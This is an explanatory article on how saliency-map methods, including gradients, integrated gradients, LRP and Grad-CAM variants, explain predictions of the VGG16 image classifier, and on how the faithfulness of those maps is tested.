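# Saliency Maps of the VGG16 Image Classifier: How the Methods Differ and How Their Quality Is Tested

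## VGG16 and the problem of checking an explanation

A saliency map is a grid of scores laid over an image, each showing how much that place in the image mattered to one output of a classifier. Software usually displays the scores as a heat map, with high scores in bright colours. (The term also refers to predictions of where people will look first in a picture.) Researchers make these maps because an image classifier returns only labels and probabilities. In the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, for example, a network called VGG16 labels a photograph of ramen "soup bowl" with a probability of 50%, but that output doesn't show whether the bowl, the egg or the chopsticks produced the label. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced one of the first methods for making maps to answer such questions, and many others followed. Two methods applied to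 the same prediction often give clearly different maps, and it is hard to know which, if either, to believe.

Much of the research on this problem uses VGG16. Simonyan and Zisserman introduced it in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), which compared networks of 11 to 19 layers. VGG stands for Visual Geometry Group, their research group at Oxford, and 16 is the number of layers with learned weights. They trained the networks on data from the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest with 1.3 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes. In the 2014 contest, their team came second in classification and first in localisation, the task of drawing a box around the object.

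### From photograph to 1,000 scores

VGG16 receives a photograph as 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Its first layer is a convolution, which slides filters across the image. Each filter is a small set of learned weights that covers a patch of 3 × 3 pixels at a time. At each position, it multiplies the patch's 27 colour values by 27 weights, adds the results and then adds a constant. The sum is large where the patch matches the filter's pattern, such as an edge with light above and dark below. Since the same 28 parameters apply at every position, the sums form a grid, called a feature map, that shows where the pattern occurs. The first layer has 64 filters and produces 64 feature maps. Each map is still 224 × 224 because a border of zeros around the image lets the filter be centred on the edge pixels.

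Each convolution is followed by a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero. VGG16 has 13 convolutional layers in five groups (two, two, three, three and three), with a max-pooling step after each group. Max-pooling divides each feature map into 2 × 2 blocks and keeps only the largest number in each block, which halves the map's width and height. The later layers apply their filters to the feature maps of the layer before, so their patterns are combinations of earlier patterns. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks*, sorted image patches by the activations they caused. In the eighth convolutional layer, neighbouring patches shared a texture or a simple shape, such as fur or water, while in the thirteenth they shared a subject, such as cars, insects or dog faces.

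The fifth max-pooling step leaves 512 feature maps of 7 × 7, or 25,088 numbers. Three fully connected layers follow, in which every unit has its own weight for every number in the previous layer. The first has 4,096 units and therefore about 103 million weights, roughly three quarters of the network's 138 million. The second also has 4,096 units, and the third has 1,000, one for each class. These layers no longer keep the spatial grid. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, gave this loss of spatial information as their reason for taking a map from the last convolutional layer.

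Those last 1,000 numbers are the logits, the raw class scores. A final step, softmax, turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

probability of class c = exp(logit of c) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over all classes

Most saliency methods explain a class's logit rather than its probability, because the probability also depends on the logits of the other classes. Suppose there were only three classes, with logits 5, 3 and 1. The first class would have a probability of 87%. If the second logit fell from 3 to 1, the first class's probability would rise to 96%, although its own logit had not changed. An explanation of the probability would therefore mix evidence for the class with evidence against the other classes. Simonyan and colleagues chose the logit for this reason when they generated images typical of a class, and they used the same score for their saliency maps.

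The rest of the subject also needs the gradient of a logit at a pixel, which is the rate at which the logit changes when that pixel's value changes slightly and all the others stay fixed. If the gradient is 0.2, raising the pixel's value by 0.1 raises the logit by about 0.02. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes all 150,528 of these rates in one pass from the logit back to the image. ReLU and max-pooling block part of that pass. Slightly changing a negative number does not change the output of a ReLU, and slightly changing a number well below the largest in its block does not change the output of pooling, so the gradient is zero in both cases. Because gradients describe only slight changes, they do not directly give what the logit would be if the dog in the picture were gone.

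### Why the last grid is coarse

VGG16 has four max-pooling steps before its last group of convolutions. Each step halves the grid's width and height, from 224 to 112, 56, 28 and then 14. The thirteenth convolutional layer therefore produces feature maps of 14 × 14 cells, and neighboring cells are 16 pixels apart in the photograph.

The area that can affect a cell is much wider than 16 pixels. This area is the cell's receptive field, and Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive a general formula for its width. Start with 1. For each layer, add the filter width minus one, multiplied by the spacing in pixels of the cells that the layer takes as input. A 3 × 3 convolution thus adds twice the current spacing, and a 2 × 2 pooling step adds the spacing once and then doubles it. For VGG16 up to the last convolution, group by group:

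1 + (2 + 2 + 1) + (4 + 4 + 2) + (8 + 8 + 8 + 4) + (16 + 16 + 16 + 8) + (32 + 32 + 32) = 196

The running totals agree with the layer-by-layer figures that Yu and colleagues list:

| After | Feature maps | Grid | Spacing of cells, in pixels | Width of receptive field, in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 2 | 64 | 224 × 224 | 1 | 5 |
| Convolution 4 | 128 | 112 × 112 | 2 | 14 |
| Convolution 7 | 256 | 56 × 56 | 4 | 40 |
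| Convolution 10 | 512 | 28 × 28 | 8 | 92 |
| Convolution 13 | 512 | 14 × 14 | 16 | 196 |
| Last max-pooling | 512 | 7 × 7 | 32 | 212 |

Two side-by-side cells of the last convolutional layer draw on almost the same pixels, because their receptive fields overlap in 180 of 196 columns. Only the four central cells have receptive fields that lie wholly inside the photograph. A corner cell's field extends past the edge into zero padding and covers 106 × 106 real pixels.

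When software stretches a 14 × 14 map over the photograph, each cell covers a patch about 16 pixels wide. The region that strongly influences the cell is wider than this patch but narrower than the cell's theoretical receptive field, which is 196 pixels wide. Pixels near the centre of that field have more routes by which to affect the cell than pixels at its edge. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) showed that influence falls off from the centre in a bell shape, and that the pixels with substantial influence fill only a fraction of the theoretical field. A heat map does not show the extent of this region.

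### Why researchers kept using an outdated network

Better classifiers replaced VGG16 within a couple of years, but researchers kept using it to study explanations, partly because it is simple. It has a single path from the image to the logits, whereas later designs such as ResNet and Inception have branches that split and rejoin. A rule for passing scores backwards through the network needs to cover only convolution, ReLU, max-pooling and fully connected layers. The trained weights are also free. Simonyan and Zisserman released their two best models, Selvaraju and colleagues used an off-the-shelf VGG16, and the open-source toolbox MMClassification offers one that ranks the correct class first for 71.62% of ImageNet test images. Once papers on a few well-known methods had included VGG16 maps, anyone with a new method had a reason to publish some too.

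Results on VGG16 may not apply to other networks, because its cells are unusually local. Araujo and colleagues computed a final receptive field of 483 pixels for ResNet-50 and 1,311 for Inception v3, so every cell in their last grids can draw on the whole of a 224-pixel photograph. When a corner cell in VGG16's last convolutional layer gets a high score, the far side of the picture cannot have activated it, whereas in those later networks it could have. Two papers that disagree about a method may also have tested slightly different versions of VGG16. Published top-1 error rates on ImageNet run from 24.4% to just over 30%, depending on the weights and on how the testers crop and rescale the images, and some studies first retrain the network on another dataset.

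### What people compare when they compare maps

Noise is the easiest property of a saliency map to see. A noisy map has high scores on isolated pixels scattered among low ones, with no visible pattern. People dislike noise, but a clean map is not necessarily better. Training does not force a network's sensitivity to vary smoothly from pixel to pixel, and if the sensitivity varies abruptly, an accurate map will look noisy.

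Resolution is how fine a map's grid is. A map in pixels has 50,176 scores, and a map from the last convolutional layer has 196. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that a coarse map can show where the cat is in a photograph without showing why the label was "tiger cat", because the stripes are too fine for the map to capture.

When a photograph contains a cat and a boxer dog, a class-sensitive method produces different maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer". The two logits are different functions of the same pixels, so a method that returns the same map for both is probably missing something about at least one of them. Selvaraju and colleagues also require a good map to highlight the named object. This is reasonable for a tool that finds objects, but as a standard for explanations it assumes that the network's evidence for a cat lies on the cat.

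The most important property of an explanation is faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe it as how accurately an explanation "reflects the true reasoning process of the model". They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Their paper is about language software, but the distinction applies equally to images.

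A saliency map can be faithful to the classifier and still look wrong to a viewer, as an experiment with wolves and huskies illustrates. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose. When this classifier labels a husky in snow as a wolf, a faithful map highlights the snow and leaves the animal dark. A viewer who doesn't know how the classifier was trained will think that map is broken, and will find a false map that highlights the muzzle and ears more sensible.

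Their own LIME map did highlight the snow, but *LIMEtree* (2020) casts doubt on how it was produced. LIME covers pieces of the photograph and records how the prediction changes. It had filled each covered piece with that piece's average colour, which for snow is off-white, so the versions meant to have no snow still looked snowy. When the pieces were filled with black instead, LIME gave a different explanation of a husky photograph. This weakens the map as independent evidence that the classifier relied on snow, but the choice of training photographs and the 60 predictions still support that conclusion.

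Ordinary classifiers also use backgrounds, so a map that gives high scores to pixels outside the object is not necessarily wrong. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Networks trained on ImageNet lost between 6 and 14 percentage points of accuracy when the new background came from a random class instead of the object's own class. Networks trained on backgrounds alone, with the objects removed, classified 40 to 50% of images correctly among nine classes, where guessing would give 11%. Yu and colleagues report a suggestive case for VGG16 itself. When they projected the network's activations for a photograph of a mousetrap back into pixels, only the head of the mouse remained. They attributed this to how often mice and mousetraps appear together. Their explanation is reasonable, but it rests on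 a picture of the same general kind as the maps in dispute.

### No list of the relevant pixels

We can count a classifier's mistakes because each test photograph comes with a correct label, but there is no correct answer to check a saliency map against. For the bowl of ramen, one map of VGG16 suggests that the eggs and chopsticks together led to the label, and another suggests that the bowl's shape and some of the ingredients did. *Saliency Maps* concludes that "we just do not know" which is right.

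Jacovi and Goldberg advise against asking people to supply the missing answer. People who understood the network well enough to judge an explanation of it would not need the explanation. If they mark the pixels that ought to matter, they describe how they would do the task themselves, which is a standard of plausibility. The problem is worst when the network makes a mistake, because that is when an explanation is most useful and human reasons for the wrong label are hardest to find.

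Anyone can download VGG16's 138 million weights and print every intermediate number for a photograph, but there is no agreed way to reduce those numbers to one score per pixel. Suppose a photograph shows two identical dogs, and the logit for their breed depends only on the stronger of two dog detections, much as max-pooling keeps only the largest number. Painting over either dog alone leaves the logit unchanged, but painting over both makes it drop sharply. How much the left dog matters therefore depends on whether the right one is still there, yet a heat map has room for only one score at each place. This format assumes that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption, but do not endorse it.

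They find two more assumptions behind existing tests of faithfulness. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently must be at fault. The second is that a model that makes similar decisions on similar inputs has reasoned similarly, so its explanations should be similar too. Both assumptions give researchers something to measure in place of the missing list, but both are open to dispute. For example, two networks could surely reach the same labels through different reasoning.

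Jacovi and Goldberg also expect every method to fail such tests somewhere. A map approximates the network with far fewer numbers, so it will be wrong for some inputs, and a persistent search can find them. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a particular model, task and kind of input. For saliency maps, that is a better question than whether a method is faithful at all, but it is harder to answer because one counterexample no longer settles it.

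## Methods that trace the score back to single pixels

The methods in this group start from the logit of a chosen class and work backwards through the layers until every pixel has a score. *Saliency Maps* sorts these methods by what their scores mean. In some, a score measures how much the logit would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. In others, a score is the pixel's share of the difference between the logits for two images, such as a photograph and a black image. If those logits were 12 and 2, the method would divide the difference of 10 among the pixels. A slight change to a pixel can have no effect on the logit even though the pixel accounts for a large share of the difference, so two maps of one prediction can disagree without either being wrong.

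### The vanilla gradient

Simonyan and colleagues began with an easy case. If the logit were simply a weighted sum of the pixel values, the size of a pixel's weight would show how much that pixel mattered. VGG16 is not a weighted sum, but very close to any one photograph it behaves like one, and the weights in that approximation are the gradients. Their map, now usually called the vanilla gradient, is

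score of a pixel = the largest of |∂S/∂R|, |∂S/∂G| and |∂S/∂B|

where S is the logit and R, G and B are the pixel's three colour values. The software runs the photograph forward through the network, backpropagates the logit, and keeps the largest absolute gradient at each pixel. A pixel with gradients of 0.02, −0.05 and 0.01 gets a score of 0.05. A high score means that a small change to the pixel would move the logit a lot, either up or down.

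Taking absolute values discards the gradient's sign, which is hard to interpret in photographs. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out that a dark ball on a bright background would have negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background positive ones, although both are equally good evidence for "ball". They got clearer maps from ImageNet photographs with absolute values. For handwritten digits, which are always white on black in the dataset they used, a positive gradient does indicate evidence for the class.

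### Three ways back through a ReLU

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) originally used DeconvNet to see which pattern in a photograph had activated a particular cell of a feature map. They kept that one activation, set all the others in the layer to zero, and ran the layers in reverse. To reverse max-pooling, the software records where the largest number in each block was. On the way back, it returns each value to its recorded position, sets negative values to zero, and applies the layer's filters flipped vertically and horizontally, repeating these steps down to the pixels. Starting from a logit instead of a cell gives a map for a class.

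Simonyan and colleagues showed that DeconvNet does nearly the same calculation as backpropagating a gradient. Both methods use the flipped filters at a convolution, and both send each value back through max-pooling to the position of the largest number. They differ only at the ReLU, where backpropagation blocks a value if the ReLU's input was negative on the forward pass, while DeconvNet blocks a value if the value itself is negative, regardless of that input.

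Guided backpropagation applies both blocks. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced it for a network built without max-pooling, so DeconvNet had no recorded positions to use. For the network's higher layers, DeconvNet produced no recognisable structure, while guided backpropagation gave sharp pictures.

Four units are enough to show all three rules:

| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Unit D |
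|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the ReLU on the forward pass | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Value arriving from the layer above | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Vanilla gradient passes on | 0.5 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| DeconvNet passes on | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation passes on | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit B is off, so changing its input slightly would do nothing to the logit, yet DeconvNet passes on 0.8. Unit C is on and lowers the logit, and only the vanilla gradient keeps that information. (*Saliency Maps* gives the correct formula for DeconvNet, but its explanation in words brings in the forward pass, which DeconvNet's ReLU rule ignores.)

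Only the vanilla gradient therefore gives true derivatives of the logit. Scores from DeconvNet and guided backpropagation do not measure the effect of a small change in a pixel. They are not shares of a total either, because their sum has no useful meaning. A strong guided backpropagation score shows at most that the pixel is connected to the logit through units that were active and whose combined influence on the logit, as the method computes it, was positive.

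Discarding negative values loses more than the evidence against a class. It also loses evidence that works by double negation. Consider a tiny network with two inputs, adapted from one in Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*:

f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

At (0.2, 0.2), raising either input by 0.1 raises f by 0.1, because it shrinks a quantity that the formula subtracts. Because of that subtraction, the value that reaches the ReLU in the backward pass is −1. DeconvNet and guided backpropagation set it to zero, so both inputs get a score of zero. The same can happen in VGG16 wherever a pattern raises a class's score by switching off a unit that lowers that score.

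Guided backpropagation produces clean maps, and Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found it the sharpest of the related methods they tried on VGG16. But it may have a serious drawback, because Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, found that its VGG16 maps stay almost the same whichever class they are meant to explain.

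### Why raw gradients look noisy

A vanilla gradient map usually looks like scattered dots that are somewhat denser around the object. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that the network may really depend on scattered pixels, but they favour the explanation that the gradient changes abruptly between images that look identical.

Such jumps are likely in a ReLU network because the gradient jumps to a new value whenever a small change to the image switches a ReLU on or off. VGG16 has millions of ReLUs, and training does not prevent the jumps. Smilkov and colleagues demonstrated the effect by moving one photograph in tiny steps towards a copy with slight random noise. The photograph and the copy looked the same to a person, and the network classified every image along the way correctly. Yet the gradients for a single pixel's three colour values varied widely, even relative to the largest gradient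 in the whole image.

If the dots come from these swings, averaging over many nearby images should remove them. SmoothGrad does this:

SmoothGrad map = (1/n) × sum of the gradient maps of n copies of the image, each with fresh random noise

The noise is Gaussian, and the user chooses its standard deviation and the number of copies. Smilkov and colleagues recommend a standard deviation of 10 to 20% of the range between the lowest and highest pixel value. For pixels from 0 to 255, that is about 25 to 50, which makes the copies visibly grainy. They saw little change in the saliency map beyond 50 copies.

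About 50 copies are enough because each additional copy reduces the fluctuations less. If each gradient is a stable value plus an independent fluctuation of typical size s, the average of n gradients has a fluctuation of typical size s/√n. With 50 copies, √50 is about 7.1, so the fluctuations shrink about sevenfold. Another 50 copies would double the computing time but only bring the reduction to tenfold. In practice, the gradients of neighbouring copies may be partly correlated, which makes the reduction smaller. If the software takes absolute values, it must do so after averaging, so that positive and negative fluctuations can cancel first.

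SmoothGrad measures the effect of a small change, averaged over grainy copies of the photograph. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes this as giving up a little local precision for a much clearer map. Whether this makes the map more faithful depends on what the user wants to know. The abrupt gradient at the original photograph is a real property of the network, but it is a poor guide to how the network responds to slightly different images. Most people who look at a heat map probably care about more than an infinitesimal change.

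Smilkov and colleagues present their explanation of the noise as a conjecture, and cleaner maps do not prove it. They note that random noise might affect some textures more than others, which could also sharpen a map. Their evidence came from Inception v3 and a small digit classifier rather than VGG16, and they judged the results by eye. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviews a rival explanation, that the dots come from irrelevant features that happen to pass through the ReLUs. On that view, the remedy is to block weak signals during the backward pass rather than to average maps.

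SmoothGrad also adds some noise of its own. A white pixel is at the top of its range, so about half of the random changes push it to a value that no photograph can contain. *AdaptGrad* (2024) calls the result inherent noise and reports a proportion as high as 12.62% in a simple experiment. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* recommends keeping every noisy copy within the valid range, which avoids these impossible values.

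Even display settings change how noisy a map looks. A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest, and if the colour scale stretches to include them, the map may look almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap the scores at the 99th percentile. Two pictures of the same vanilla gradient can look quite different if only one uses this cap.

### When the gradient is zero

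Averaging doesn't help much when the gradient is flat over a whole region. In the two-input network from before, the ReLU's input at (1, 1) is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so its output is 0 and f is 1. The two inputs together have raised f from its value of 0 at (0, 0), but both gradients at (1, 1) are zero because a slight change to either input leaves the ReLU off. This is called saturation. The evidence is already more than sufficient, so a little more or less of it makes no difference. Setting only one input to zero doesn't reveal its role either, since f stays at 1, as in the case of the two identical dogs.

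Saturation also defeats gradient times input, one of the simplest ways to estimate shares:

score of input i = xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

For a weighted sum, this is exactly what each input contributes. For a network, *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) explains it as an estimate of how much the output would change if the input went to zero, assuming the gradient stayed the same all the way. At (1, 1) the estimate is zero for both inputs, so the full value of f is attributed to the constant 1 in the formula.

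Gradient times input implicitly compares the image with an image of all zeros, whose colour depends on the preprocessing. If zero means black, the pixels of a black ball on a white background always score zero, as Smilkov and colleagues point out. VGG16's usual preprocessing subtracts the average colour of the training photographs, so zero is a dull grey, and pixels of that grey score zero instead. Multiplying by the image can also make a map look more informative than it is, because sharp edges in the photograph appear in the map even where the gradients have no edges.

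Integrated gradients makes the comparison explicit and follows the gradient all the way. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it as

score of input i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ at the point b + t(x − b) dt

where x is the image and b is the baseline, a reference image that stands for missing information. The integral is the average gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the image. In practice, the user picks a baseline, such as a black image, and the software makes a series of images that brighten evenly from black to the photograph. It computes the gradient at each one, averages the gradients, and multiplies each average by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total to within 5% of the correct value.

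In the small network, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs through the points (t, t). Both gradients are 1 until t reaches 0.5, where the ReLU switches off, and 0 after that. Each gradient averages 0.5 along the line, and multiplying this by the input's change of 1 gives each input a score of 0.5. The scores add up to 1, which is the change in f.

This property, that the scores of all inputs sum to f(x) − f(b), is called completeness. It holds for integrated gradients on any network, and users can easily check it to see whether they took enough steps. It does not guarantee that each pixel's share is right. If the path raised x₁ from 0 to 1 first and x₂ afterwards, all of the change in f would happen while x₁ rose, so x₁ would get 1 and x₂ would get 0. These scores sum to 1, just as 0.5 and 0.5 do, so they also satisfy completeness.

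Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it treats inputs with identical roles identically, and they prove that no other single path always does so. But averaging over several paths can give a different answer. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, the smaller value. Averaging over the two orders in which the inputs could change gives each of them half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result seems "somewhat subjective". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews several later sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients, and makes a similar objection. The proofs strengthen the case for the method, but each assumes a particular kind of attribution and path from the start.

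The baseline matters at least as much. If the comparison starts from (0.5, 0) instead of (0, 0), f rises only from 0.5 to 1, and the scores at (1, 1) become 1/6 and 1/3. If it starts from (1, 0), where f is already 1, both scores are zero. Each result is correct for its own baseline, so a score from integrated gradients means little unless the reader knows which baseline was used.

For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no visible content, and suggest a black image. They were explaining probabilities, and a black image gives most classes a probability near zero. Its logits need not be near zero, so the pixel scores for a logit add up to the difference between the photograph's logit and the black image's logit, not to the photograph's logit itself. Black pixels in the photograph also get a score of exactly zero, because they do not differ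 from the baseline. Wang and colleagues list alternatives, including blurred images, random pixels and an average over many baselines, and say that each has disadvantages.

Integrated gradients can look noisy too. As the image brightens, the class probability often rises sharply early on and then levels off. The gradients after that point should contribute little in total, but Wang and colleagues describe work showing that they still make up a noticeable part of individual pixels' scores. One modification stops the sum where the prediction levels off. Another chooses a path that changes the pixels with the smallest gradients first.

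DeepLIFT, introduced by Shrikumar and colleagues, handles saturation in a single backward pass. At a ReLU, it replaces the gradient with the change in output divided by the change in input, both measured from the baseline. Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 0.5. Each input of the small network again gets 0.5. DeepLIFT is fast, but two networks that compute the same function can get different DeepLIFT scores if their layers are arranged differently, which never happens with integrated gradients.

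### Sharing out the logit layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, also divides up a score, but it does not need the user to choose a baseline image. It gives the logit a relevance equal to its own value. Every unit then hands its relevance down to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to it:

relevance of unit i = sum over units j of (aᵢwᵢⱼ ÷ Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) × relevance of unit j

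Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i, wᵢⱼ is its weight in unit j, and the sum in the denominator covers all the inputs of unit j. Suppose three inputs contribute 3, 1 and −2 to a unit with a relevance of 6. The contributions total 2, so the inputs receive 9, 3 and −6, which again add up to 6. With contributions of 3, 1 and −3.9, the total is only 0.1, and the inputs receive 180, 60 and −234. Practical versions add a small number to the denominator to prevent such large values.

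Apart from that safeguard, this basic rule gives the same map for VGG16 as gradient times input. In *Not Just a Black Box*, Shrikumar and colleagues prove this for networks of ReLUs and max-pooling, provided the denominators include each unit's added constant. A unit's activation multiplies the relevance it receives from above and divides the relevance it passes down, so it cancels. Once this has happened in every layer, the pixel's relevance is its value times a sum over the active routes, where each route contributes the product of its weights. That sum is the gradient. The basic rule therefore has the same zero baseline and saturation problem as gradient times input.

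Other versions of LRP treat positive and negative contributions separately. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, give the general form, in which the positive shares have a weight α and the negative shares a weight β, with α − β = 1. Setting α to 1 and β to 0 gives the positive-only rule:

relevance of unit i = sum over units j of ([aᵢwᵢⱼ]⁺ ÷ Σₖ [aₖwₖⱼ]⁺) × relevance of unit j

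The superscript plus means that negative numbers count as zero. With contributions of 3, 1 and −2 and a relevance of 6, the inputs receive 4.5, 1.5 and 0. The denominator can no longer come close to zero through cancellation, and for a positive logit every score is zero or above, which gives smooth maps. Each score is a share of the logit, but an input that lowered a unit's activation receives no relevance from that unit, even if the unit would have been twice as active without that input.

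Excitation backpropagation uses the same rule but starts with 1 instead of the logit's value. A cell's score is then the probability that a random walk passes through it. The walk begins at the logit and steps down one layer at a time, moving to each of a unit's inputs with probability proportional to that input's positive contribution. The problem is that walks from different classes tend to end up in the same places, because they soon pass through the same strongly active units. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the starting point matters less as the number of layers grows.

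Contrastive excitation backpropagation is meant to restore the difference between classes. It adds an artificial output unit for "not this class", with the same incoming weights as the class but with opposite signs. The software computes shares for both outputs and subtracts the artificial unit's shares from the class's. Suppose three units contribute 3, 1 and −2 to the logit. The ordinary shares are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. For the artificial unit, the contributions are −3, −1 and 2, so the shares are 0, 0 and 1. The difference is 0.75, 0.25 and −1, and the positive-only rule carries it down through the remaining layers. A part of the image that feeds all three units equally gets a score of zero, however active it is. A positive score therefore means that a place supports the class more than it counts against it, rather than giving the place's share of the whole logit.

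## Methods that score regions

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at VGG16's last convolutional layer, before it reaches the pixels, and scores the 196 cells of that layer's 14 × 14 grid. Other methods cover parts of the photograph and record how the class score changes, which requires no backward pass. Both approaches score regions, and their maps usually look much cleaner than vanilla gradient maps.

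### Grad-CAM step by step

Grad-CAM grew out of class activation mapping, or CAM, which works only on networks that average each feature map of the last convolutional layer to one number and pass the averages to a single fully connected layer. The weights of that layer show how much each feature map counts towards a class. VGG16 has three fully connected layers and no averaging step, so researchers have to replace those layers and retrain the network to use CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues avoid this by calculating the weights from gradients.

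On VGG16, the software runs the photograph forward and keeps the 512 feature maps of 14 × 14 cells. It then backpropagates the logit S of the chosen class to those cells, which takes it only through the fully connected layers and the last max-pooling step. Each feature map now has 196 gradients, and their average becomes its weight:

weight of feature map k = (1/196) × sum over all cells of ∂S/∂Aₖ(cell)

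Here Aₖ(cell) is the activation of feature map k at that cell. The weights combine the 512 feature maps into one:

score of a cell = ReLU(sum over k of weight of k × Aₖ(cell))

Suppose a feature map for pointed ears has a weight of 0.5 for "tiger cat" and one for dog muzzles has a weight of −0.4. A cell with activations of 3 and 0 then scores 1.5, while one with activations of 0 and 5 scores −2, which the ReLU changes to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues use the ReLU because negative cells probably belong to other objects. They also reverse the signs of the gradients to map the regions that count against a class.

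Finally, the software enlarges the 14 × 14 grid to 224 × 224 pixels by bilinear interpolation, which makes the values change gradually between cell centres.

Guided Grad-CAM is meant to restore the fine detail. It multiplies the stretched Grad-CAM map, pixel by pixel, by a guided backpropagation map, so a pixel scores high only if it scores high in both. For "tiger cat", the result shows the cat's stripes and ears and leaves out the dog. But Grad-CAM selects the region, and guided backpropagation produces nearly the same lines for every class. The visible stripes are therefore weak evidence that the network used stripes to recognise a tiger cat.

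### What averaging can hide

In a network built for CAM, the gradient is the same at every cell of a feature map, so averaging the gradients loses no information. VGG16's first fully connected layer has a separate weight for each position, so its gradients differ from cell to cell. Max-pooling adds to the differences because it normally passes a gradient to only one cell in each 2 × 2 block, which leaves at least 147 of each map's 196 gradients at zero.

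A single feature map of 2 × 2 cells is enough to show what can go wrong:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient | 0.9 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Grad-CAM score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| HiResCAM score | 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Grad-CAM weights a feature map by the average of its gradients, so it shows nothing for a map whose gradients average zero. Yet if one fully connected layer follows directly, the top left cell, with an activation of 4 and a gradient of 0.9, adds 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 to the logit. Averaging can also highlight irrelevant cells. If all four cells have an activation of 4 and the gradients are 0.8, 0, 0 and 0, the weight is 0.2 and Grad-CAM gives every cell 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, although three of them have no effect on the logit.

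HiResCAM, from Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, skips the averaging. It multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same cell and then adds up the feature maps:

score of a cell = ReLU(sum over k of ∂S/∂Aₖ(cell) × Aₖ(cell))

Draelos and Carin prove that in networks with a single fully connected layer, HiResCAM's sums, before the ReLU, equal each cell's contribution to the logit. The proof doesn't cover VGG16, which has three such layers. In VGG16, HiResCAM amounts to gradient times input with the feature maps as the input, so it can still miss evidence because of saturation.

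In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) tested these methods on a version of VGG16 that could not use the bottom of the image. They removed the last max-pooling step, fixed at zero all weights connecting the lower nine of the 14 rows of cells to the first fully connected layer, and trained the network on ImageNet. The bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, then had no effect on any logit. The network still placed the correct class among its top five for 87.0% of test images, compared with 90.4% without this restriction.

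They then made 100 images, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the blind strip. They measured a map's strength as the square root of the sum of its squared scores. On average, the blind strip had 22.7% of the whole map's strength for Grad-CAM and zero for HiResCAM. A uniform map would have given about 49%, so Grad-CAM favoured the visible part, but it still highlighted pixels that could not have affected the classifier's output.

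HiResCAM's maps had a different error. They were blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although pixels as low as row 170 could affect the prediction. The lowest cells that the network could use, in the fifth row, are centred about 72 pixels from the top, and their receptive fields reach 98 pixels further down. HiResCAM correctly gave the unused cells no score, but stretching its grid over the photograph made the area that the network used look too small.

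Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM measure the weights directly instead of using gradients. Score-CAM stretches each feature map to the size of the photograph, multiplies the two, and bases the map's weight on the resulting score. Ablation-CAM sets each feature map to zero and uses the relative drop in the score. In the same test, Score-CAM scored 19.9% and Ablation-CAM 21.0%, little better than Grad-CAM, so the gradient itself is not the problem with Grad-CAM. All three methods apply one weight to a whole feature map, even if the later layers use only part of it.

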